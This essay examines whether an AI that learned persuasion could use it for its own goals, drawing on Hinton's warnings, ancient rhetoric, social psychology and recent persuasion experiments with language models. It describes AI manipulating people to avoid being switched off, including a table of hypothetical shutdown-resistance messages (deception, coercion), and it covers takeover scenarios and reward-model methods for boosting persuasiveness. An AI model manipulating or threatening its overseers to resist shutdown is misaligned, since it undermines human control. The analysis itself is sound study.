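# Could a machine that has learned the art of persuasion use it for its own ends?

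## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

In AI persuasion, an artificial intelligence system communicates with someone to try to change what they believe or do. These systems are mostly language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained first to predict text and then to converse and carry out tasks. A political campaign, a charity or a swindler can use one to persuade an audience. A more disputed claim is that a system might use persuasion to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

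Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, presented that idea in an October 2023 television interview, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*. Scott Pelley asked how he would answer people who thought that if systems became malevolent, we could "just turn them off". Hinton replied that the systems would be good at manipulating people because "they'll have learned from all the novels that were ever written", along with Machiavelli's books and the record of political intrigue.

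Hinton's remark was about a machine manipulating the person who could switch it off. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reported it that way two days later. Pelley's question assumed the machine was malevolent, and Hinton addressed only what it would be able to do. When Pelley asked separately why machines would want to take over, Hinton was much less definite, saying only that "it's not clear we can stop them ever wanting to".

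He had made a fuller argument that May, at a conference Brown covered in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with its other goals, and that people would not notice a much smarter machine manipulating them. Even if the machine could not act directly, it could get people to act for it. Storyboard18's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots* (2025) reports a later interview in which he cited studies where AI matched humans at manipulation, and beat them when both could see the target's Facebook page. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes him as saying that the systems picked up the skill "just from trying to predict the next word" in the documents on the web, because people do so much manipulating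 in them.

The worry is older than these systems. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, says such an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support, and encourage people to do what it needs done. Bostrom's machine might first have to build its social skills, for instance by being good at AI research. Hinton added an easier route, in which the skills arrive as a by-product of predicting text. In September 2026 he was arguing that AI may derive subgoals of its own, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Two months later, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that an AI system working against human control could "recruit human allies", as quoted by Gibbs (2026)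 in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

### How a language model comes by its skills

A language model starts as a network of adjustable connections, with no dictionary or grammar in it. Developers train it to predict each next word in an enormous body of text, using an automatic procedure that strengthens the connections behind good predictions and weakens those behind bad ones. The resulting network has plenty of linguistic knowledge, but "it wasn't put in by people", as Hinton said in a 2018 lecture quoted in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026). He thinks the same process produces understanding, because predicting the next word of a sentence very accurately requires understanding the sentence. If he is right, a system that can continue a begging letter or a seducer's speech has learned something about begging and seduction.

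This inference has a gap. A novel shows what one character says and how the author has another respond, but not how a real listener would have responded. A model could therefore learn what persuasion looks like on the page without learning what works, and only experiments on real people can distinguish the two.

The second stage of training, called post-training, can close that gap. It covers whatever developers do to a model's behaviour after the model has learned to predict text. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report. They may give the model good conversations to copy. They may also build a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, and favour the replies with the highest scores. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for persuasion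 in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations with real people to teach it to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The language model then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the listener saw the one with the top score.

Novels don't provide that kind of feedback, so Hinton's account, in which the skill comes "just" from prediction, is incomplete. The same researchers tested two releases of GPT-4o that were the same size but that OpenAI had post-trained differently. One moved people 3.5 points further than the other on a 100-point scale.

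### Six premises

Hinton's few sentences bundle together several assertions, and different kinds of evidence bear on each. Pulled apart, they come to six.

1. A language model can learn persuasive technique from text.
2. Planning adds to it: a system does better if it chooses its words for their effect several steps later, and not only for the next reply.
3. Personal data adds to it. Fitting a message to what the persuader knows about one listener goes by the name of personalisation, or microtargeting in politics.
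4. The effect survives outside experiments, among people whom nobody has paid to sit and listen.
5. A system would use the skill for its own ends, meaning goals that no developer, deployer or user gave it and that arose from its training or its situation.
6. Defences would fall short, whether they lie in the listener's own scepticism, in the developer's safeguards or in law.

Any one of these conditions can be true while the claim as a whole is false. People could misuse a very persuasive system that has no goals of its own, but the system wouldn't be pursuing its own ends. If a system does have its own goals but can shift opinions only in paid surveys, it could do little to advance them through persuasion.

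The premises also differ in importance. If planning and personal data turned out to add little, a more modest version of the claim could still hold. The other four premises must all be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 24 per cent. They are not independent, since a system persuasive enough to work on strangers in ordinary life is presumably also harder to defend against. The combined chance would therefore be higher than 24 per cent, but the claim would still be less likely than any one of the four premises.

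For the claim to hold, the machine must pursue its own ends, which public discussion often confuses with pursuing someone else's hidden aim. If a firm instructs its chatbot to steer customers towards a more expensive plan without telling them, the aim is hidden from the customers but belongs to the firm. Evidence that the chatbot succeeds is evidence of its ability to persuade, but not of whether a system would ever form such an aim unprompted.

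Linch (2026) makes a similar case in steps in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, and openly acknowledges the weakest step. Linch is seriously worried about the whole claim but still sees a large gap between how well AI persuades in the laboratory and in the real world. The essay puts the systems of mid-2026 somewhere between expert and the best humans in laboratory settings, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world, which "has mostly not been affected by those results".

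### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Much of the disagreement about AI persuasion arises because people have different kinds of influence in mind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) provides the most useful distinctions. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person can, at least in theory, resist, and divides it into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the listener's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

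Coercion falls outside persuasion altogether. It confronts a person with an incentive that he or she cannot reasonably refuse, typically a threat, and it does so openly, whereas manipulation usually depends on the listener not noticing. (Not everyone accepts that last condition; El-Sayed and colleagues mention a philosophical argument that some manipulation happens in plain view.)

Suppose an administrator is about to shut down an AI system for the weekend, and the system asks to stay on to finish a job. The request can take at least five forms.

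| Kind of influence | What the system writes | Why it counts as that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | "The job is 80 per cent done and a restart would cost six hours. The log is in the shared folder." | The administrator can open the log, and can still decide that six hours do not matter. |
| Manipulation without a falsehood | "After the week you've had, do you want to be the one explaining on Monday why it has to start again?" | The message works on tiredness and fear of blame, and offers no reason for running the job. |
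| Deception | "Your manager approved this an hour ago." (No manager did.) | The message plants a false belief. |
| Coercion | "If you stop the job, your private messages go to the whole office." | An open threat takes away any reasonable choice. |
| Persuasion of a mixed kind | The true figures from the log, followed by the remark about explaining things on Monday. | Evidence and pressure arrive together. |

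Persuasion usually mixes rational argument with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames the client's body. Selective truth is at least as hard to classify. If the log is accurate but the system doesn't mention that nobody needs the result before Thursday, every statement would still pass a fact-check. Most persuasion experiments involve something similar, because researchers instruct a model to argue one side.

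*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper that tests these ideas on people, offers a clearer way to tell rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation succeeds by bypassing that scrutiny. The paper also separates two harms. Any attempt at manipulation does a process harm, even if the listener is unmoved, because it fails to respect the listener's capacity to reason. An outcome harm occurs only if the listener changes a belief or an action and is worse off as a result.

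Good reasons can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who has good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal but doesn't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. In Hinton's scenario, a system with bad ends might pursue them for a long time using accurate statements and valid arguments, and a safeguard that checked only for lies would catch none of this.

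### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In the standard experiment, researchers recruit people and ask how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to talk with a language model that either argues for the statement or chats about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

In an invented example, the persuaded group's average rises 14 points, from 40 to 54, while the comparison group's rises one point, from 40 to 41. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 13 points. The comparison group shows how much answers would have changed anyway, because people answer a repeated question a little differently or want to seem open-minded. Random assignment ensures that the two groups differ at the outset only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured.

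In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed this pattern with ten British policy questions. They averaged three 0–100 ratings for each person. The comparison group talked to ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

Some published figures come from a weaker method, in which raters judge how persuasive a message seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticize OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for using this method, because earlier research rarely finds that the messages people rate as persuasive are the ones that change minds.

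A 13-point effect, even if sound, is an average. It could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that one person in five moved by 65 and the rest didn't move. Its size also depends on what the conversation is compared with. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation with GPT-4o beat a 200-word message from the same model by only about 3 points, so a leaflet would achieve much of what a conversation achieves compared with no message.

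A model's effect on people's agreement also doesn't predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both support for real petitions and actual signatures after models urged people to sign. In the second of its two studies, people who had the persuasive conversation were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But across the fifteen experimental conditions of the first study, the size of the effect on opinion was almost unrelated to the size of the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). An agreement score can therefore overstate or understate how likely people are to act.

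Persuasion also fades with time. About 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2026 contest between AI and human experts five to ten months after the conversations, and found that an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. At those rates, the invented 13 points would be about 5 after a month and less than 2 by the following year. That would greatly weaken an attempt to influence an election next spring, but it wouldn't affect a decision somebody makes at the end of the conversation, such as whether to press a switch.

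The largest omission is the need to find an audience. Chen and colleagues point out that a person must receive a message before they can accept it, and that experiments skip the first step by paying participants for their attention. If only one person in fifty would have had the conversation unprompted, a 13-point effect among those people comes to about a quarter of a point across the whole population. This is the main reason to doubt that laboratory figures carry over to elections. It applies much less to the case Hinton was asked about, because the people who could switch a system off are often the people who work with it every day. But those people are not much like the volunteers in the experiments, who had little to lose by being agreeable when they talked to a stranger about public policy or about how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

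## What does the human body of persuasive technique contain?

The first premise, that a language model can learn persuasive technique from text, depends partly on what there is to learn. Hinton mentioned novels, which show persuasion in action, and Machiavelli. People have also written explicit instructions on how to persuade for some 2,400 years, beginning with Greek handbooks that Plato mocked. The ancient works are out of copyright and free to read online, so a model trained on a large share of the web will almost certainly have them in its training data.

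### Plato's doctor and his kinds of soul

Gorgias was a famous teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speech. In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated 1925), he boasts to Socrates that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery. When the doctor couldn't persuade them, Gorgias could, "by no other art than that of rhetoric". He also claims that if a rhetorician and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the rhetorician would get it.

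At the bedside, the speaker helps someone who knows medicine, and the patient gets treatment, though Gorgias doesn't mention whether he persuades the patient by explaining the treatment or by frightening him. In the assembly, the speaker takes the doctor's place, and the city ends up with a physician who doesn't know medicine. Plato has Socrates challenge the assembly case by getting Gorgias to agree that an orator is more convincing than a doctor only to people who know no medicine. Socrates concludes that the orator needs no knowledge of the subject, only "some device of persuasion" that makes him look knowledgeable to the ignorant. If Socrates is right, an engineer should be harder to fool about the machine she maintains than about tax law.

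Gorgias argues that a teacher of persuasion isn't to blame if a pupil misuses it, just as a boxing teacher isn't to blame if a pupil hits his father. This treats the skill and the purpose as separate, like the first and fifth premises.

Socrates is more constructive in Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated 1914). He has a low opinion of the handbooks of his day, which were collections of devices. Evenus of Paros had invented covert allusion and indirect praise, and Tisias and Gorgias could make small things seem great, as Plato has him recall. Knowing the devices, Socrates argues, is like knowing which drugs warm people, cool them or make them vomit. A physician also has to know which patient needs which drug, when, and how much of it. A real art of rhetoric would therefore require a speaker to:

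1. describe the soul, and establish whether it comes in one kind or many;
2. explain what acts on it, and how;
3. classify souls and speeches, match them, and explain why a kind of speech persuades one kind of soul and fails with another;
4. recognise each kind of soul in a living person;
5. know when to speak and when to keep silent, and when to be brief, pitiful or intense.

In Plato's Phaedrus, Socrates says that anyone who leaves out a step has no claim to the art, and Phaedrus remarks that mastering it seems a great task. Neither man attempts it, and Socrates says only that souls are "of such and such kinds" without listing them. He also describes a shorter method that some teachers recommended, which was to forget the truth and aim at whatever sounds probable. In court, a speaker who followed this advice would sometimes suppress what actually happened because it was unlikely.

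### Aristotle's types of listener

Plato's pupil Aristotle defines the art in his *Rhetoric* as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion". The skill is seeing what would work, whether or not the speaker uses it. A speech can persuade in three ways: by making the speaker seem trustworthy (*ethos*), by putting the listeners into a certain state of feeling (*pathos*), or by proving the point or appearing to (*logos*).

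Aristotle thought character might be the most effective of these, especially where certainty is impossible and opinions differ. He meant the trust a speaker earns through the speech itself, not through reputation, so a stranger can earn it too. He worked out what the speech must show by asking how advice goes wrong. An adviser may not know what is best, may know but be too dishonest to say so, or may not care enough about the listener to recommend it. A speaker who shows good sense, good character and goodwill removes all of these reasons for doubt.

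The main form of argument in a speech is the enthymeme, a deduction that leaves out a step the audience can supply. In Aristotle's example, a speaker who wants to show that the athlete Dorieus won a crown need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everyone knows the prize there is a crown.

- **Stated:** Dorieus has won at the Olympic games.
- **Unstated:** The prize at the Olympic games is a crown.
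- **Conclusion:** Dorieus has won a contest in which the prize is a crown.

An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise unstated. In Aristotle's example, a speaker who wants to show that Dorieus won a crown need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows the prize is a crown. Aristotle recommended the form because ordinary audiences cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. But an enthymeme can hide a weak step. "He has been asking who holds the keys, so he is planning something" depends on the unstated premise that only plotters ask about keys, and a fact-checker who looked only at the spoken words would find nothing wrong.

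The alternative to the enthymeme is the example. A speaker might argue that Dionysius, who wants a bodyguard, means to make himself a despot, because Peisistratus and Theagenes both asked for one and then became despots. Aristotle observed that speeches built on examples persuade just as well, but that enthymemes get louder applause. Chen and colleagues base their objection to OpenAI's use of raters on the same difference between applause and persuasion.

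Book II covers the emotions one at a time. To arouse any of them, a speaker must know what state of mind makes people prone to it, whom they feel it towards, and on what grounds. Aristotle defines anger as a painful impulse to take revenge for an undeserved slight. People who are already suffering anger easily, above all at anyone who makes light of their trouble, so a sick man resents disregard of his illness and a poor man disregard of his poverty. A slight from a friend angers people more than one from a stranger, and even forgetting someone's name can anger them. Mockery angers people most when they half suspect that it is accurate, while those who are sure of their own excellence can ignore it. The orator must put the hearers in this state of mind and present the opponent as someone who deserves their anger. A speaker who points to a real insult is drawing attention to a relevant fact,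 but one who invents an insult is deceiving the hearers in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense.

Aristotle then describes types of audience. The young, he says, are hopeful, prefer noble deeds to useful ones, and trust people readily because they have not yet often been cheated. The old have "often been taken in", add a "perhaps" to everything, and care mainly about what is useful. The powerful are ambitious for great deeds, and responsibility makes them serious. Aristotle also says that people think well of speeches that reflect their own character, so a speaker who wanted a city to build a sea wall could promise the young that it would make the city famous, show the old what the last flood cost, and tell the powerful that nobody else could get it done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that these chapters are about how listeners are disposed to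 respond emotionally, not about the speaker's own character.

The portraits rest on no data, and the one of the old as small-minded, cowardly and forever talking about the past is close to an insult. Aristotle also set a limit on how finely rhetoric could classify people. Medicine has a theory of what will cure a certain class of patients, but not of what will cure Socrates or Callias, and rhetoric likewise deals with "men of a given type" because individuals vary too much for systematic knowledge. Personalisation is an attempt to get past that limit, and the third premise is that it succeeds.

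### What the Romans added

Roman writers adapted the Greek theory for working lawyers. The earliest systematic Roman manual, according to BYU's *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, included a detailed dictionary of figures of speech that writers still consulted in the Renaissance. Quintilian's *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920) gave the orator three aims: to instruct, to move and to charm.

Quintilian's most useful advice is on the arrangement of a speech, which he said "is to oratory what generalship is to war". A prosecutor should open with a strong argument, put the weaker ones in the middle and save the strongest for the end. A defender should usually answer the most serious charge first, because the judge will be thinking about it anyway. But if the minor charges are obviously false and the serious one is hard to answer, Quintilian advises refuting the minor ones first, so that the judge starts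 to doubt the serious one. The defender must then promise to answer the serious charge later, or the delay will look like fear. An advocate also has to work out which points the judge will accept at once and which need a gradual approach.

### What psychologists have tested

None of these writers ran an experiment. Modern social psychologists have tested persuasive techniques, often ones they took from salespeople and fundraisers, and found more modest effects than Gorgias claimed.

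The American psychologist Robert Cialdini spent time among professional persuaders and reduced what he saw to six principles in his book *Influence* (1984). People return favours, stick to their commitments, copy others, defer to authority, say yes to those they like, and want what is scarce. He later added a seventh, that people favour those with whom they share an identity. Each habit is usually sensible. Copying other diners is a decent way to choose a restaurant, but an owner can exploit it by filling the window tables with friends.

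Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) tested the copying principle with cards in hotel bathrooms. They found that 35 per cent of guests reused their towels when the card appealed to concern for the environment, and 44 per cent did when it stated that most other guests reused theirs. Bohner and Schlüter (2014) tried similar cards in two German hotels and found the message about other guests no better than the environmental one. Reuse was already high there, which may have left little behaviour for the message to change.

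Requests made in sequence have a longer experimental record. In the foot-in-the-door technique, a persuader gets agreement to something small and then asks for something large. Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing household products. When this was the first request, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days before. The usual explanation is self-perception, meaning that people who have helped once see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. Dolinski, a psychologist in Wroclaw, objected that people get several requests a day and grant some and refuse others, so it's hard to see why one small favour days earlier should settle how they see themselves.

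*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has obtained an effect as large as that of the original experiment. The researchers repeated the experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and compliance fell over the following decade.

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order by making the large request first. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, which almost everyone refused, and then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who heard only the zoo request. Supposedly, people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment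 with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. They found almost the same pattern, according to their own account in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. FORRT's replication database entry, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, records this as a success and lists no other replication. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) pooled 35 years of studies and found that the technique had a small effect on whether people agreed to the second request, but no reliable effect on whether they carried it out.

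The foot-in-the-door technique is useful only if the listener grants the opening request, while the door-in-the-face technique is useful only if the listener refuses it. A persuader who has memorised both still has to guess how a particular listener will answer.

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, describes when people are persuaded by arguments and when they rely on other cues. People who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments (the central route). Others rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials (the peripheral route). Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told students that their university might require them to pass a demanding exam before graduating. When the exam was to start the following year, the students responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. When it was to start in ten years, long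 after they had left, they were influenced more by whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

The model also predicts that good arguments make more difference to people who enjoy thinking. Many Labs 3, a replication project (Ebersole et al., 2016), found no sign of this among more than 3,000 participants. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) did find the effect using a revised procedure. So the prediction may well be correct, but the effect is too fragile for a persuader to rely on.

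Moral reframing is closer to Aristotle's advice about fitting a speech to its audience. The persuader argues for a position from values the listener already holds. Few people do this without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, only about one in ten appealed to values that conservatives tend to stress, such as loyalty. Yet conservatives who read that same-sex couples were proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage more than those who read an argument based on fairness. Most of the evidence for reframing comes from surveys like this one, which measure agreement right after reading. Such surveys are weaker evidence of lasting change than a field experiment would be.

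Field experiments have tested deep canvassing, in which a canvasser on the doorstep asks about the voter's experiences, listens without judging and offers a story in exchange. In 2015 *Science* retracted the first celebrated study, by LaCour and Green, after Broockman, Kalla and Aronow showed that its data could not be genuine. Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran a real experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Conversations of about ten minutes made voters' feelings towards transgender people roughly 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and the change lasted at least three months.

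Kalla and Broockman (2020) followed this with three larger experiments involving 6,869 voters. Attitudes to immigrants and transgender people were still more favourable at least four months later, but by only 0.08 of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a voter from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Canvassers who presented arguments without exchanging stories had no detectable effect. The effect of exchanging stories was small but still better than that of ordinary campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on whom people voted for was zero.

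### Moves, diagnosis and timing

Most of this inheritance consists of persuasive moves, from the enthymeme to the opening request that nobody will grant. A smaller part is about diagnosing the listener, and includes Plato's account of the kinds of soul, Aristotle's account of the young and the old, and the questions canvassers ask on the doorstep. The smallest part is about order and timing, on which Quintilian is more useful than most of the psychologists. These three parts correspond to technique, personal data and planning in the first three premises.

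Cicero, in *De Oratore*, describes a case that needed all of them. The speaker, Marcus Antonius, grandfather of Mark Antony, says that before a difficult case he acts like a careful physician and finds out what the judges think, what they expect and which way they lean. He once defended Gaius Norbanus, a politician on trial over a riot in which a stone struck the most senior man in the senate. The facts were against him. But some of the judges were mourning friends who had died when the general Caepio lost an army, and others hated Caepio over a dispute about who could sit on juries.

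Antonius began hesitantly and asked the court to excuse him, since Norbanus had served under him and he could hardly refuse to help. Then he argued that some uprisings in Roman history had been just, and that this one was an understandable reaction to Caepio. Once he saw that the judges were with him, he turned gentle and begged them to spare an old man's feelings. He said as little as possible about the law of treason, which was the actual charge. Sulpicius, the losing prosecutor, recalls that Antonius moved "gradually and tacitly", while others did not yet suspect where he was going. Cicero wrote this decades later, as a dialogue, and doubtless tidied it up.

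A student could learn Antonius's techniques by reading the speech, but no handbook contained what he knew about those particular judges. He could change his tone at the right moment only because he was watching their reactions. Antonius thought that an orator who wants to rouse anger or pity should really feel it, although he allowed that someone with even greater skill might succeed by faking it.

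A language model can learn persuasive techniques from its training text, though how well they work when it uses them is a separate question. Facts about a particular listener have to come from the conversation or from data that somebody supplies. Because the model can't see the listener's face, it has to judge its timing from the listener's written replies, unless it has some other signal.

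## Which techniques work when a language model uses them?

A language model can learn a fundraiser's methods from its training text and never use them, because it continues other kinds of text just as readily. The skills it uses in a conversation depend on what people ask for and on any later training.

The easiest way to get a model to use a technique is with a prompt, an instruction it receives before the conversation starts. The prompt can state only the goal, or it can name a strategy and describe it in detail. Post-training for persuasion takes more work. Developers adjust the model, or choose among its replies, using records of what persuaded real people.

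Hackenburg and colleagues tried both in three experiments, run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part 76,977 times. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Every model had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The participants were paid online volunteers who could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

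A large model can get much of its persuasive skill from text prediction, without being trained specifically to persuade. The researchers took some open models that had only been trained to predict text and trained them on 100,000 general conversations, which made them usable for chat but taught them nothing about persuasion in particular. In the first experiment the largest of them, Llama 3.1 405B, moved people 8.7 points, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-4o (8.4). The smallest, a version of Qwen about one eight-hundredth the size, moved them 1.2 points, which is hard to tell from zero.

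### Eight prompts compared

Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The simplest was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven gave the model the role of a canvasser with a speciality.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain prompt (points, all experiments) | Claims per conversation (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, data and studies that the listener is unlikely to know | +2.3 | 21.8 |
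| Mixture | Choose freely among all the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up different kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell a moving personal story and invite one in return | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the listener's values and argue from them | −0.8 | 2.1 |
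| Deep canvassing | Ask, listen and reflect before offering any reasons | −1.5 | 2.4 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |

The plain prompt, which gave no advice, moved people by 8.3 points, and the information prompt moved them by 10.6, which is 27 per cent more. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt, although even deep canvassing shifted opinions by about 7 points.

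This looks like a poor result for techniques that have worked for human persuaders. The models did mostly follow their instructions. GPT-4o graded a sample of 1,000 conversations, and for each prompt the strategy with the highest score was the one the model was supposed to use. (No person checked those grades.)

But some of the prompts only loosely copied the original techniques. The storytelling prompt asked for a story about somebody the canvasser had recently spoken to online, so the model had to invent the person. The deep canvassing prompt asked the model to listen and then supply evidence or anecdotes, whereas the canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiments relied on exchanging stories. Asking questions also presumably leaves less time for persuading in a short typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may find an AI less empathic than a human, and warn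 against concluding that these strategies are weaker in general. Their study tested a chatbot's version of each technique in typed conversations about public policy that lasted a few minutes.

### The number of claims

Claim density, the last column of the table, comes close to predicting the order of the rows. It is the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in a conversation. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average count agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

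Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44 per cent of the explainable differences in persuasiveness among all the experimental conditions, and for 75 per cent among the commercial models. They found the same pattern when they replaced the count with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. This is reassuring, because the software that counts claims might count more of them in a certain style of writing.

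The relationship between claim density and persuasion is looser than those figures suggest. The correlation across the prompts was 0.77, but the uncertainty interval was 0.09 to 0.99. In the third experiment, the model made nearly three times as many claims with the social norms prompt as with the plain one, but was 0.9 points less persuasive. "Most people in Leeds support this" is a checkable claim, but it gives the listener little reason to think the policy would work.

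Adding more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced about 17 more claims than the plain prompt. At 0.3 points each, they should have added about 5 points, but the gain was 2.8. Claim density was the best predictor the researchers found, but they did not isolate it as the cause, because they randomised the prompts and not the claims. A prompt that brings out more facts may also bring out a more confident tone or a better-organised case.

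### The loss of accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and counted a score above 50 as accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the professionals' average. Overall, 81 per cent of claims passed. The share fell when the prompt called for information, and it fell furthest in the models that made the most claims. These are the figures from the third experiment:

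| Model | Claims per conversation, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt | Persuasive effect, information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | 11.8 |

A conversation of average length with 27.8 claims would include a new one about every twenty seconds, and more than a third of them would be wrong. Grok-3 made even more claims and got most of them wrong, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 got more than 30 per cent of its claims wrong, about as many as a small Llama model. The error rate for GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

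When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed all their conditions, they found that for a given total number of claims, having more false ones never went with significantly more persuasion, and in some of the experiments it went with less. To test whether the falsehoods made the model more persuasive, they also told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. This test was weak, and less informative than the analysis of all the conditions, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

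False claims therefore look like a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply. That is less worrying than if the falsehoods themselves had made the model persuasive. But a model that could look up its facts might make just as many claims with far fewer errors, and these results give no reason to think it would persuade any less.

### Training a model to persuade

The researchers' post-training for persuasion had four steps.

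1. **Collect conversations.** The first experiment provided tens of thousands, each with the listener's opinion before and after.
2. **Imitate the best ones.** A large change of opinion may be due to an easy topic or an open-minded listener, so the researchers first calculated how far each person would be expected to move, given the issue, the person's starting opinion and facts such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations that beat this expectation by the most, and trained models to copy 9,270 of them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
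3. **Train a reward model.** They cut conversations off after the first exchange, the second and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how far the listener would have moved by the end.
4. **Select replies.** The reward model then picked each reply from the persuading model's 12 drafts (20 in the third experiment).

Suppose a listener objects to a new railway because her own bus route has closed. The persuading model drafts three replies. The first expresses sympathy, the second cites passenger forecasts, and the third describes a town where a new station brought the buses back. If the reward model predicts final shifts of 5, 7 and 9 points, the third reply is sent. This selection doesn't change the persuading model itself.

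Choosing replies with the reward model worked on two open Llama models, adding 2.3 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate successful conversations, added 0.3, which is within the range of chance. One likely reason is that the record of a successful conversation doesn't show which parts of it worked, so a model that imitates it copies the padding too.

The smaller Llama, which has 8 billion connections, gained the most. Its effect rose 51 per cent, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers infer that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system. That is a fair worry, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose the small model's replies at every turn, so the whole system was much larger than anything that runs on a laptop.

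The reward model added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models. The researchers suggest the gain was small because these models' drafts resemble one another, which leaves less to choose between.

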